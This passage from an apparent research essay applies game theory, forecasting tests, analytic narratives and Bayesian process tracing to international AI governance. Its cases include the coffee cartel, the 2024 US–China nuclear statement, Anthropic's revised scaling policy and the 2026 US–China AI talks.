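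The running example with c = 2 is a stag hunt with two stable outcomes. If each extra unit of payoff from an action instead multiplies the odds of choosing it by about 2.7, there is only one predicted outcome, in which each country restrains about 40 percent of the time. Under the same assumption with c = 1, each country restrains about 29 percent of the time, whereas under ordinary theory both always race. But if players respond five times as strongly to payoffs, the game with c = 2 again has two stable outcomes. Countries almost never restrain in one and restrain about 98 percent of the time in the other. A forecaster therefore needs data on how strongly people in similar situations respond to payoffs.

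In a 2017 comparison, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown found that models that allow for error and limited reasoning predict people's choices in one-shot games better than equilibrium does. In 2025 Jian-Qiao Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network on people's choices in a large collection of two-player games, and it predicted new choices better than the leading theories, including models of this kind.

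Language models can also predict players' choices from what they say to each other. In *Large Language Models Can Predict Human Strategic Decisions*, Gonzalez-Fernandez, Lu and Normann gave OpenAI's GPT-5 and paid human forecasters the same transcripts of conversations that players had before three laboratory games, and asked them to predict what each player would do. GPT-5 consistently beat the humans, and it did best when the players' interests were aligned and both could speak. Almost all of its advantage came from correctly predicting cooperation. Both GPT-5 and the humans struggled to predict defection.

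That weakness matters for an agreement to restrain AI, where the main worry is a partner that promises restraint and then races. GPT-5 may have interpreted the conversations more accurately, or it may just have been more likely to predict that players would keep their promises, in games where most did. Distinguishing the two would require knowing how often it predicted cooperation from players who then defected.

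Language models can also generate artificial players whose choices can be used to train a simpler program. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?* with a game in which a computer, acting as a travel agent, shows a person one review of a hotel. The person accepts or rejects the hotel, and the two play again. They compared seven methods that used data from 110 people, from artificial players or from both. The methods predicted between 77.5 and 80.1 percent of human choices correctly. A program trained on enough artificial data could predict better than one trained on the human data, but its confidence was a worse guide to how often it was right.

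Real data are scarce in AI governance, which makes artificial players appealing but also hard to check. The hotel study needed real choices to compare its artificial players against before it could show that they were useful.

An earlier experiment studied decisions closer to those governments make. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, had 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, then had language models simulate teams in the same crisis. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. These models are long out of date, but the more capable ones were no better at imitating the experts. Forecasters would often want to know how a different leader would act, but describing the simulated players as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths"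 made no significant difference to the models' choices.

### From the laboratory to decisions about AI

Experimenters set the payoffs, collect thousands of similar choices and learn within minutes whether a prediction was right. None of this is possible for the race to AGI, which will happen only once and whose payoffs nobody knows. A program that predicts 80 percent of hotel bookings has learned from many people in the same position, but there are no other governments in the position of the United States and China to learn from.

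Bueno de Mesquita's method works better for a unique event, because experts can score the parties even when a negotiation has no precedent. It is still a poor fit for some of the most important decisions, such as a secret breakout, because a government planning one isn't bargaining over a point on a public scale. He says the model is also less likely to work when the same actors deal with each other repeatedly and make side deals. The United States and China might well make such deals, trading inspections for chip exports or for something unrelated to AI.

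### Designing a fair test

Models could be tested on AI negotiations the way they were tested on the 2015 Paris climate talks. In *Predicting Paris*, Sprinz, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2016) put 13 disputed issues on 100-point scales and scored the positions of 16 countries and groups, using 185 documents and interviews with negotiators. They ran two models, the newer one described above and the Exchange Model, in which parties trade concessions across issues. They also asked 38 experts to predict the outcomes directly, and published all the forecasts before the final round of talks.

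The experts' combined forecast was significantly more accurate than individual experts' forecasts, and the two models didn't differ significantly. The Exchange Model would be worth including in a test on AI talks because it allows for deals across issues, which Bueno de Mesquita's model leaves out.

For a round of AI talks, each team should publish its forecasts, the expert scores it used as inputs, its code, and its rule for ending the bargaining. The baselines should include the assumption that nothing changes, the weighted mean of the same expert scores, and the average of the experts' own predictions. If a model beats only the no-change assumption, that shows its inputs are useful, but not that its game adds anything.

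The test should also score probabilities, because counting correct predictions can reward forecasters who always predict the usual outcome. Suppose one round of talks in ten ends in agreement. Someone who always says "no agreement" is right 90 percent of the time but never predicts an agreement. The Brier score, a common measure, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for an agreement, 0 for none), so lower is better. Always giving agreement a 10 percent chance scores 0.09 on average. A model would have to score lower than that, which requires giving higher probabilities, on average, to talks that succeed than to talks that fail.

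One summit won't provide enough issues to show whether a model forecasts better than the weighted mean. If the model's average error is three points smaller, as on the nine European issues, and the difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of ten points across issues, it would take about 45 independent issues for the lead to reach twice its standard error. Paris had 13, and issues in the same negotiation aren't independent. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes a geopolitical forecasting tournament that collected more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events in two years. AI diplomacy alone probably couldn't supply that many events, but researchers could add export controls, safety standards and national laws, and report the results for US-China talks separately.

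## How analytic narratives pair a game with a historical case

Scoring a forecasting model takes dozens of events, but a government considering an agreement on AI may know of only one or two similar past agreements. *Analytic Narratives* (Bates, Greif and colleagues, 1998) proposed a way to learn from a single case. An analytic narrative is a historical study built around an explicit game, whose implications the analyst checks against the record. The book uses this approach to explain civil war and peace in medieval Genoa, royal finances in France and England, the spread of conscription, the stability of the United States before its Civil War, and an international agreement on coffee.

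### From a story to a game and back

Two of the five restated the approach much later. Combining the account by Levi and Weingast (2022), in *Analytic Narratives and Case Studies*, with the guidelines in Bates, Greif and colleagues (2000), *Analytic Narratives Revisited*, gives roughly this procedure:

1. Read the history to find the main actors, what each wanted, when they had to decide, and which options and rules they faced.
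2. Build a game that has the actual outcome as an equilibrium.
3. Work out what else should be true if the game is right, including how the outcome would change in other circumstances and what the actors expected from the options they rejected.
4. Check these implications against evidence.
5. Revise the game or the story where they disagree, and start again.

Most of the book's games are in extensive form, meaning the players move in turn and the analyst can draw their choices as a tree. Solving the game backward from the last move rules out any threat that a player wouldn't want to carry out when the time came.

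The branches that nobody took matter in the third step. An appendix to the 1998 book describes a country that keeps a large, expensive army and a neighbor that doesn't attack. The army may be deterring the neighbor, or it may be a waste of money because the neighbor never wanted to attack. Both explanations fit the peace equally well. To choose between them, a historian needs evidence of what the neighbor thought would happen if it attacked. Analysts would face the same problem if inspectors reported no violations during a pause in AI development, because the inspections might be deterring both countries, or neither might want to cheat.

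Bates and colleagues also advise against using a ready-made game unless it clearly helps the explanation. They name the prisoner's dilemma as one of several models that are "often very uninformative", because whether the players solve their problem depends on details that the standard version leaves out, including one in their coffee case.

### Why a buyer helped a sellers' cartel

Brazil and Colombia, the two largest coffee exporters, tried in the 1950s to raise prices by getting producers to limit their exports. They succeeded only in the early 1960s, when the International Coffee Organization was created. According to Mongin (2018), a survey also called *Analytic Narratives*, Robert Bates explains the delay by arguing that the United States came to favor the cartel only later, although, as the largest buyer, it would have to pay the higher prices.

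Bates began with a model of oligopoly, in which a few large sellers decide how much to sell. Buyers in such a model usually just respond to the price, so it doesn't explain why a buyer would help the sellers. He replaced it with a model of political economy, which can include governments and companies with other interests.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and aren't from Bates's chapter. Suppose a coffee producer has a quota of 1 million bags and another 500,000 in storage. The producer is too small to affect the price, which is $50 a bag if the other producers keep to their quotas and $30 if they don't. Shipping each extra bag costs $5. The stored coffee has already been grown, so the cost of growing it doesn't affect the decision to ship it.

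| This producer | Others keep their quotas | Others exceed their quotas |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps its quota** | $50 million | $30 million |
| **Exceeds its quota** | $72.5 million | $42.5 million |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Importing countries can make cheating less profitable by turning away some of the extra coffee. When the other exporters keep their quotas, the extra bags cost $2.5 million to ship and are worth $25 million if they all get through, so cheating stops being profitable once importers turn away at least 90 percent of them. The United States bought only half of the world's imports, so it couldn't turn away enough alone if the extra coffee could go to Europe instead.

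The game needs an earlier move, in which the United States decides whether to help. At 1962 trade volumes, each additional cent per pound cost American buyers about $30 million a year. If an agreement raised the price by five cents, Washington would join only if it valued the political benefits at more than $150 million a year. The crux is then how much Washington cares about stability in the coffee-growing countries, which wouldn't change if the producers trusted each other more.

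### Checking the coffee game

*The International Coffee Agreement* (Bilder, 1963) provides some independent evidence. It was written decades before Bates's chapter by a State Department lawyer who belonged to the American delegation at the 1962 negotiations, and it describes several attempts by producers to limit exports without importers' help. In 1957 seven Latin American countries agreed on quarterly quotas in Mexico City, but failed to curb exports effectively. By 1960 a broader agreement covered 28 producing countries and about 90 percent of world exports. Some members still exceeded their quotas, and the others had trouble policing them, partly because no importing country belonged.

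These attempts are unusually helpful because they show what happened when the United States stayed out. Historians often have to guess what actors expected from an option they rejected, but here the governments had already tried it.

American policy changed in 1961. President Kennedy announced in March that the United States would consider commodity agreements case by case, and in August Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon offered to help enforce coffee quotas with import controls. Under the agreement that followed, every shipment from a member needed a certificate of origin, and importing members had to refuse members' coffee that lacked one. In some circumstances they would also limit imports from countries outside the agreement. Dillon had also promised to urge other consuming countries to join, which makes sense if producers could otherwise have avoided American checks by selling elsewhere.

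Bilder attributes the change in American policy to concern about political stability and the need for foreign aid in coffee-growing countries. Bates gives a similar explanation but adds that Brazil and Colombia warned the State Department about communism, and that their lobbying succeeded once some large American coffee companies supported it. A game that treated the United States as a single player would leave out those companies, and therefore part of the reason the policy changed when it did.

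Some of the evidence also fits other explanations. Bilder says the producers' quotas were too high to affect prices much, and their agreement did nothing about overproduction, so it might have disappointed them even if perfectly enforced. The Eisenhower administration had generally opposed commodity agreements, so the change may reflect the new president's economic views as well as fear of communism.

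An earlier episode supports the political explanation. In 1940, when the war had closed European markets, the United States and 14 Latin American countries divided the U.S. coffee market into quotas, and the United States agreed to limit imports from everyone else. Bilder reports that the agreement raised prices substantially and was meant partly to strengthen relations with Latin America. It lapsed soon after the war. The later agreement collapsed in 1989, as the Cold War was ending. That timing also fits the political explanation, though it can't rule out other causes.

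Other commodities are harder to explain. Coggins, an economist, calls the coffee agreement the exemplar of its kind and says that agreements on cocoa, sugar, natural rubber and tin had modest success at best. Those agreements also included importers, so having importers as members can't be enough to make an agreement succeed. A defender of the coffee game could reply that importers had weaker political reasons to enforce the other agreements, but she would need evidence of that for each commodity, rather than assuming it to save the game.

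### Elster's charge of excessive ambition

The social theorist Jon Elster severely criticized the 1998 book in a review titled "Rational Choice History: A Case of Excessive Ambition" (Elster 2000). He objected that the book tried to explain large, complicated events with simple models of rational choice, attributed intentions to people without proving that they had them, and gave too little attention to emotion and uncertainty.

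The objection about intentions is serious for the coffee case. Even if the agreement did help keep Latin American governments stable, that wouldn't prove Washington joined for this reason, since a policy can have useful effects that nobody planned. The speeches by Kennedy and Dillon are better evidence, but politicians often give respectable reasons in public. Internal memos comparing the cost of coffee with the risk of revolution would be stronger evidence.

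The five authors replied to Elster in the same issue of the journal. In *Analytic Narratives Revisited*, a reply to three other critics that covers closely related points, they concede that the introduction was a manifesto that promised more than the chapters delivered. They also accept that it is too early to call analytic narrative a method, and describe it as an approach with a few guidelines.

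Bates and colleagues concede less about uncertainty. Their example is the revolution of 1688, in which the English elite helped remove King James II. James wouldn't have tampered with Parliament the year before if he had been sure the elite would help remove him, and they wouldn't have revolted if they had been sure of losing an armed conflict. The revolution could happen only because both sides were unsure how a conflict would end, and a game can represent that uncertainty. However, Bates and colleagues also say that they chose subjects in which randomness wasn't too severe. An analyst of AI can't choose her subject that way, because governments may be very unsure what the technology will do.

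Levi and Weingast now accept that resentment and similar emotions can explain people's choices. They say that decision rules from behavioral economics could in principle replace rational choice, but that they haven't tried this, so Elster's point still applies to their own studies. It would matter in a crisis over AI if, for example, a humiliated government raced even though it expected racing to leave it worse off.

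### Whether a model fitted to one case can fail

Bates and colleagues recommend revising a game until it fits the history. A skeptic can reply that a game revised this way will always fit. Hédoin (2017), in *History, Analytic Narratives and the Rules-in-Equilibrium View of Institutions*, discusses a version of this objection from the economic historian Gregory Clark, who complained that these studies mix up evidence and hypotheses. Hédoin agrees that the explanation is circular, since a model can change the analyst's view of what needs explaining, but he doesn't think this makes it worthless.

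Bates and colleagues say their models have about half a dozen outside factors or fewer. If each of six factors can be high or low, there are 64 combinations, and an analyst who can choose freely among them will probably find one that produces the outcome she already knows.

As a safeguard, they reject a theory if explaining the case relies "too often" on forces outside the model. This is sensible but vague, because they don't say how often is too often. Mongin (2016), in *What Are Analytic Narratives?*, gives a stricter condition. The same assumptions must also imply some other fact that turns out to be true, so that the explanation isn't just made up to fit the case.

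Levi and Weingast use the English revolution of 1688 as an example. A theory by Douglass North and Weingast holds that Parliament could keep the government to its promises after the revolution. Nobody can rerun the revolution, but if the theory is right, lenders should have become more willing to lend to the government. Government debt had never been much above 5 percent of national income, and it rose to 40 percent within eight years. England was also at war for most of that time and needed to borrow more, but need alone doesn't make lenders willing.

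Monika Nalepa's study of eastern Europe, which Mongin summarizes in his 2018 survey, involves a promise that looks even harder to keep. Some communist governments gave up power in return for a promise that the democratic opposition wouldn't later ban them from public office. Once in power, the democrats seemed to have every reason to break it. Nalepa argues that the secret police had placed informers in the opposition, and only the communists knew how many. By offering a deal, the communists signaled that there were a lot, so a purge might also hit the democrats' own parties. If so, communists with more informers should have felt stronger. They had infiltrated the opposition more deeply in Poland and Hungary than in Czechoslovakia, and they began negotiating earlier in those two countries. Three countries are a small sample, but the timing of the talks could have contradicted Nalepa's explanation.

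One game can also be applied to several cases. Frank Zagare used a game with three players, a challenger, a protégé and the protégé's defender, to analyze four decisions before the First World War. The game assumes that the protégé can switch to the challenger's side. Mongin finds this assumption convincing for the alliance between Germany and Austria in 1879 and for the Moroccan crisis of 1905–1906, but not for July 1914, when France was very unlikely to join Germany. Someone studying only 1914 could have missed this weakness.

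Robert Bates had tested a different implication of the coffee agreement years before the book. In *A Note on the International Coffee Agreement*, Bates and Lien (1984) modeled the members' decisions on quotas as a game in which some countries have more votes than others. They used the game's solution to predict which proposals could pass, then compared those predictions with the proposals that members accepted and rejected in 1982. The test concerns how the organization divided the market once it existed, so even if every prediction were correct, it would provide little evidence about why the United States joined.

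### When the story can complete the explanation

In his survey, Mongin asks whether the equilibrium matches what happened, whether the history supports the assumptions about the players, and whether evidence from outside the case supports them too. He finds that this outside evidence is often hard to get because historical records are thin. In the Genoa study, for example, Avner Greif assumes that clans weighed the profits of controlling the city against the cost of defending it from outsiders. The surviving records contain no independent evidence that they did.

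Mongin thinks the narrative can also show why one of several equilibria occurred, as long as the explanation relies on more than the facts the analyst set out to explain. Suppose two countries in a stag hunt both restrained themselves. An analyst can't infer from their restraint that they trusted each other, and then use that trust to explain the restraint. She needs separate evidence, such as a confidential estimate of the rival's intentions written before the decision.

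New evidence can also show that a game's assumptions were wrong. In 1954 O. G. Haywood, an American officer, published an analysis of the 1944 battle of Avranches as a game in which the American general Omar Bradley and the German general Günther von Kluge each chose without knowing the other's choice. Historians later found that Bradley had known von Kluge's orders because the Allies had broken the German code. Anyone who modeled a secret AI program would run the same risk, since it may take decades to find out what each side's intelligence service knew.

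Mongin thinks explanations are easier to defend when they concern specific decisions by identifiable people, such as generals, than when they concern clans or social classes over a century. But he warns that very narrow studies may add little to what historians already say. An arms control negotiation may be a good compromise, because it has identifiable negotiators and dated offers but also raises the wider question of why rivals cooperate.

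### Learning about AI agreements from older ones

The coffee case suggests that rivals that can't police each other may keep to a limit if outsiders control something they need and have their own reasons to check compliance. Coffee exporters needed access to importers' markets. The equivalent for AI might be access to advanced chips or the machines that make them, which come from a few companies in places such as Taiwan and the Netherlands.

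The analogy between the two games is also weak in three ways. Coffee had to cross a border before it earned anything, so customs officers could stop it. Chips often cross borders too, but a country can train a model entirely at home with chips it already has. A coffee producer that cheated gained only some extra sales, whereas a successful breakout in AI might be decisive. The United States didn't compete with Brazil in growing coffee, but it is one of the two main rivals in AI. Anyone who proposes a similar arrangement for AI has to say which outsider would do the checking and why it would take on the burden.

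An analyst could test the mechanism on other cases before relying on it. She might compare coffee with tin and cocoa, and with controls on nuclear materials, where a few suppliers can also refuse to sell. She should pick the cases and write down what the game implies about each before looking closely at how they turned out. Levi and Weingast point out that a scholar seldom knows a second case as well as the one that first puzzled her, so specialists in the other agreements would have to do some of this work.

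If the mechanism held up, she could tell a government that outside checks have sometimes made limits hold where the rivals' own promises had failed, and she could describe the conditions. She couldn't say from this how likely China or the United States is to accept such checks, because the historical cases only support a claim about how an arrangement works once the right parties have joined. The coffee producers needed years to get the United States to join.

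None of the examples that Levi and Weingast discuss, and none of the 11 studies in Mongin's survey, are about AI. Coe and Vaynman's study of arms control comes fairly close, because it checks a formal model against detailed history. A full analytic narrative about a decision on AI would need records of what officials expected from the options they rejected. Governments usually keep such records secret for decades, so for now it is more practical to start with older agreements.

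## Process tracing of strategic explanations in AI policy

Analysts use process tracing to test a causal explanation of one case by checking each step in the explanation against evidence. They can start from an existing game, such as the stag hunt, and test whether it describes how a particular decision came about, whereas in an analytic narrative they build a game to explain the case. Governments' internal papers on AI remain secret, but analysts can use the speeches, policies and accounts of meetings that officials and companies have already published.

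Political scientists often compare formal models with qualitative evidence without clear standards. Lorentzen, Fravel and Paine (2016), in *Qualitative Investigation of Theoretical Models*, surveyed 182 journal articles that contained formal models of international or comparative politics. Of these, 128 compared the model with evidence, and 72 of the 128 used qualitative evidence such as case studies. Modelers often dismissed their own case studies as speculative, even after using them to argue that the model was right.

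### What to check

Lorentzen and colleagues begin with the game's assumptions and, like Rodrik, focus on those that would change the conclusion if replaced with more realistic ones. Fearon's theory of tied hands, for example, assumes that voters punish leaders for breaking their word. The political scientists Snyder and Borghard studied crises in which democratic leaders made threats and then backed down. Voters punished these leaders only when the voters themselves had favored war. If that is generally true, a public threat does little to tie a leader's hands.

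An analyst should also measure the game's quantities in more than one way. Branislav Slantchev judged the balance of power in the Korean War by the number of troops in the area. On that measure, a clear Chinese threat could have deterred the United States in September 1950 but not in October. He would have concluded that a threat would have worked in October too if he had counted China's whole army, and that it would have failed even in September if he had allowed for the army's poor equipment. Which country leads in AI may similarly depend on whether an analyst counts its best models, its chips or its users.

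The next step is to check whether the actors reasoned as the model implies. Hein Goemans and Mark Fey modeled leaders who will lose office unless they win a war decisively. Such leaders may take a gamble that makes defeat more likely if it also improves the chance of a decisive victory. Speeches, reports and records of armistice talks suggest that German leaders thought this way in January 1917, when they decided to resume unrestricted submarine warfare despite the risk of bringing the United States into the war. Goemans and William Spaniel have also argued for combining formal models with process tracing.

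Finally, the analyst needs evidence that the proposed explanation predicts and its rivals don't. For example, two countries that both show restraint could be playing a stag hunt or a harmony game. To tell which, the analyst must find out whether each would still have shown restraint if it had expected the other to race.

### How much one piece of evidence should count

Political scientists sort such evidence into four tests. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) explains them with a Sherlock Holmes story. Failing a hoop test rules out an explanation, but passing doesn't confirm it. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, but failing doesn't rule it out. A straw-in-the-wind test makes an explanation only slightly more or less likely, and a doubly decisive test settles whether the explanation is right.

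Bayes' rule expresses these descriptions as numbers. In the table, an analyst starts 50 percent sure of an explanation. The two middle columns give illustrative chances of finding the evidence.

| Test | If the explanation is true | If it is false | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Smoking gun | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
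| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The chance of not finding the hoop test's evidence is 0.05 if the explanation is true and 0.5 if it is false, so failing the test lowers belief in the explanation to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 0.09. Finding the smoking gun raises it to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.03), or about 0.91.

If a government held back because it trusted its rival to do the same, its officials would almost certainly have discussed what the rival would do. The explanation therefore fails a hoop test if there is proof that they never did. A memo that read "we stop only if they stop" would be a smoking gun. Many governments that thought this way would never write it down so plainly, so the lack of such a memo is only weak evidence against the explanation.

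The same evidence can count as different tests, depending on what the analyst assumes. In Collier's example, one murder suspect is timid. A detective who assumes that no timid man could commit a savage murder will rule him out, while one who thinks it merely unlikely will keep him on the list. Two analysts who disagree about a case can look for the source of their disagreement by comparing the probabilities they would put in the middle columns.

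### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". How useful this is as a precedent for an agreement on AI depends on which game the two governments were playing. In this case, racing means letting an AI system decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and restraint means leaving that decision to humans.

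| Explanation | What the governments want | What it should leave in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Solved prisoner's dilemma | Each would automate whatever the other did, unless something stopped it | Bargaining over terms, and a way to detect or punish violations |
| Stag hunt | Each wants human control if the other keeps it too | Questions about the other side's plans, and promises that depend on them |
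| Harmony | Each wants human control whatever the other does | The same policy before the talks, and no demand for anything in return |
| Cheap talk | At least one wants to keep the option of automating | Words that are easy to abandon, and no change in weapons programs |

The most useful evidence comes from *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026). They write that the two governments negotiated the timing and context of the announcement, but not whether to follow the policy. They say each side supported human control for its own reasons, and neither made its restraint depend on the other's.

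Suppose an analyst thinks such an account would have a 5 percent chance of appearing if the statement had solved a prisoner's dilemma, 40 percent in a stag hunt, and 90 percent under either harmony or cheap talk. If she started by giving each explanation a 25 percent chance, she should now give the dilemma about 2 percent, the stag hunt 18 percent, and harmony and cheap talk 40 percent each. The account nearly rules out a solved dilemma, but it doesn't help her distinguish sincere restraint (harmony) from empty words (cheap talk).

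American policy before the talks is weak evidence for harmony over a stag hunt on the American side. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. A government that wanted human control only if China kept it too would have had a reason to wait for China. The promise is not evidence of China's reasons. To distinguish harmony from cheap talk, an analyst would need to know what each country's command systems can do, and both keep that secret.

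Werbach (2025) gives a conflicting account in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, writing that Biden and Xi "signed an agreement" that only a human could launch a nuclear strike. A signed exchange of promises would make a solved dilemma or a stag hunt more plausible. However, the words quoted from the statement affirm a need and don't make either country's conduct depend on the other's, which fits the Brookings account better.

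That account also deserves some caution, because MacCarthy and Schonander don't say how they know what the governments negotiated, and their version supports their own recommendation that future AI talks shouldn't involve bargaining. If the analyst raised the chance that they would have written the same thing after real bargaining from 5 percent to 30, the probability of a solved dilemma would be 12 percent instead of 2.

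Harmony therefore looks like the best explanation for the United States, while China's motives are still unclear. If both governments wanted human control anyway, the statement is evidence that they can announce a shared preference, but not that they could agree to slow down AI development, where each might gain by racing while the other slows down.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

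In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause developing and deploying its models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. It dropped that promise on February 24, 2026, in the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy attributes the change to a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

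For Anthropic, holding back alone is worse than racing when everyone else races (P > S), as in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. To tell the two games apart, an analyst needs to know what Anthropic would do if its rivals held back.

In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic promises that if it has strong evidence that all competitors with similarly advanced models can contain catastrophic risk, it will match or exceed their efforts, delaying its own work if necessary. A stag hunt player would behave this way. Anthropic also promises to delay if it has a clear lead, for as long as it believes the lead is significant. That fits *Racing to the Precipice* better than a stag hunt, because in that model a leader that is far enough ahead takes no risk.

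The conditional restraint explanation passes a hoop test based on the appendix, since a company that wanted to restrain itself only if its rivals did too would almost certainly say so. But a company that mainly wanted freedom to compete might make the same promise to look responsible, because it would have to act only under conditions that may never arise. If the first kind of company has a 95 percent chance of making such a promise and the second has a 60 percent chance, finding one raises the probability of conditional restraint only from 50 to 61 percent.

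It is also unclear how much the policy changed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. At first the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", but from the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's restraint was therefore already conditional in principle, and the new policy changed the default. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could relax if rivals did less, but now it starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

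The default matters because Anthropic expects that it often won't know which situation it is in. Suppose its rivals restrain themselves half the time, and Anthropic can tell what they are doing only 40 percent of the time. If it restrains itself unless it sees them racing, it will show restraint 80 percent of the time. If it restrains itself only when it sees them showing restraint, it will do so 20 percent of the time. Changing the default could therefore change the company's behavior this much even if its preferences stayed the same.

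People disagree about how binding the old promise was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of that post recalls Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Both may be right, because employees could have sincerely described the main promise without mentioning the footnote.

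### Other explanations for the same decision

Commercial pressure is the obvious rival explanation. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. This statement does little to show which explanation is right, because a company would say the same thing whether it feared that pausing alone would make the world less safe or that it would lose customers by pausing. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards, which is slight evidence that it didn't simply want to cut costs. But it had already paid to develop those safeguards, and the change affected future ones.

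Another possibility is that Anthropic couldn't have kept its promise. In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) cites a RAND report that calls the strongest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible". On this explanation, rivals matter less, because their restraint wouldn't make the standard achievable. They still matter somewhat, since a company that can't meet a standard has to either pause or drop the standard, and it loses less by pausing if everyone else pauses too.

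The old policy may also have given Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund report that the company gave this as one of its justifications for the change. In its announcement, Anthropic describes the related problem that it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. It says it added the safeguards anyway in such cases. If that is accurate, the incentive had not yet stopped it from adding them.

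The announcement gives three reasons for the change: unclear tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that one company would struggle to meet alone. A game about rivals' behavior is at best part of the explanation. Karnofsky says he had pushed for the change for about a year, which suggests it wasn't a sudden response to one competitor's move.

Anthropic's later conduct provides another test. On April 7, six weeks after the change, it announced that it wouldn't release its Claude Mythos model to the public, because the model had found previously unknown flaws in software. MacCarthy and Schonander report that it shared Mythos with selected organizations so they could strengthen their defenses, and that it released a version with added safeguards in June. A company that does whatever its least careful rival does probably wouldn't have held the model back. Anthropic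 may have been keeping its promise to restrain itself when it has a lead, but it may also have been worried about legal liability. And it restricted only the model's release, whereas the old pledge had covered training too.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown in September. A company that wanted to restrain itself alongside its rivals would have good reason to do this, but a company might also do it expecting the proposal to fail and hoping to get credit for making it. A better test of Anthropic's motives would be whether it delays training once its rivals have visibly strengthened their safeguards. That test depends on the current wording of the policy, and Anthropic issued three further versions between April and May 2026.

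### The 2026 talks between Washington and Beijing

President Donald Trump and Xi also discussed AI at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. Afterward, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors". On May 19, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

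The same two leaders had met in October 2025 and agreed to a one-year trade truce. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay written before the Beijing summit, noted that no framework for cooperation on AI had followed and said that none might emerge during Trump's presidency. Neither a change of leader nor the truce alone can therefore explain why they agreed to talk in May.

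MacCarthy and Schonander think the turning point was the Mythos announcement in April. This fits the finding in several models that a larger shared danger favors cooperation. But Bessent described the danger as criminals or terrorists getting hold of powerful models, which each government can make less likely without slowing its own AI program. The evidence that a shared danger led the two sides to talk is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are ready to restrain themselves.

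China may also have had other reasons for wanting the talks. Anthropic included no Chinese institutions in its program for sharing Mythos, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. If China mainly wanted access to American models, its delegation should raise access or export controls early on. If it was mainly worried about misuse, it should want to compare ways of testing and securing models. Political demands alone wouldn't show which motive was stronger, because they could also reflect who was sent to the talks. The two governments' AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 drifted into politics and trade partly because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

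The form of the talks could show which game the governments think they are in. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that each side share its methods and act for its own reasons, without making its safety measures depend on the other's, which would suit a harmony game. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some limits on both countries' AI development. Negotiations over limits and ways to check them would suggest that at least one government thought it needed assurance about the other.

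They hadn't reached that stage by mid-July 2026, when commentators were still debating who should attend the first meeting. On September 14, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) described AI as top of the agenda for the leaders' next meeting. Public evidence up to then showed an agreement to talk, but no agreed limit on either country's AI development.

### Secrecy, self-serving accounts and few cases

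Secrecy weakens hoop tests most. In the earlier example, failing to find evidence lowered belief from 50 to 9 percent, but that assumed the analyst would see the evidence if it existed. If one in ten such documents becomes public, the same failure lowers belief only to about 49 percent. An outsider who finds no sign that Chinese officials discussed American intentions in 2024 has therefore learned almost nothing.

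Public explanations are easier to find but harder to trust, since what a company or government says about its motives is a strategic choice. Lorentzen and colleagues give more weight to some statements made after a person leaves office, such as Hans Blix's admission that he had obscured information when reporting to the UN Security Council on weapons inspections in Iraq. Similarly, if a former Anthropic executive said that the company made a decision for revenue reasons, that would be more informative than a current executive saying that it did so for safety reasons.

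News coverage can also make one statement look like several. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Futurism quotes the same interview and names the executive as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. If his statement is twice as likely under conditional restraint as under the alternatives, an analyst who gave conditional restraint a 50 percent probability should raise it to 67 percent. Counting the two articles as separate evidence would raise it to 80 percent.

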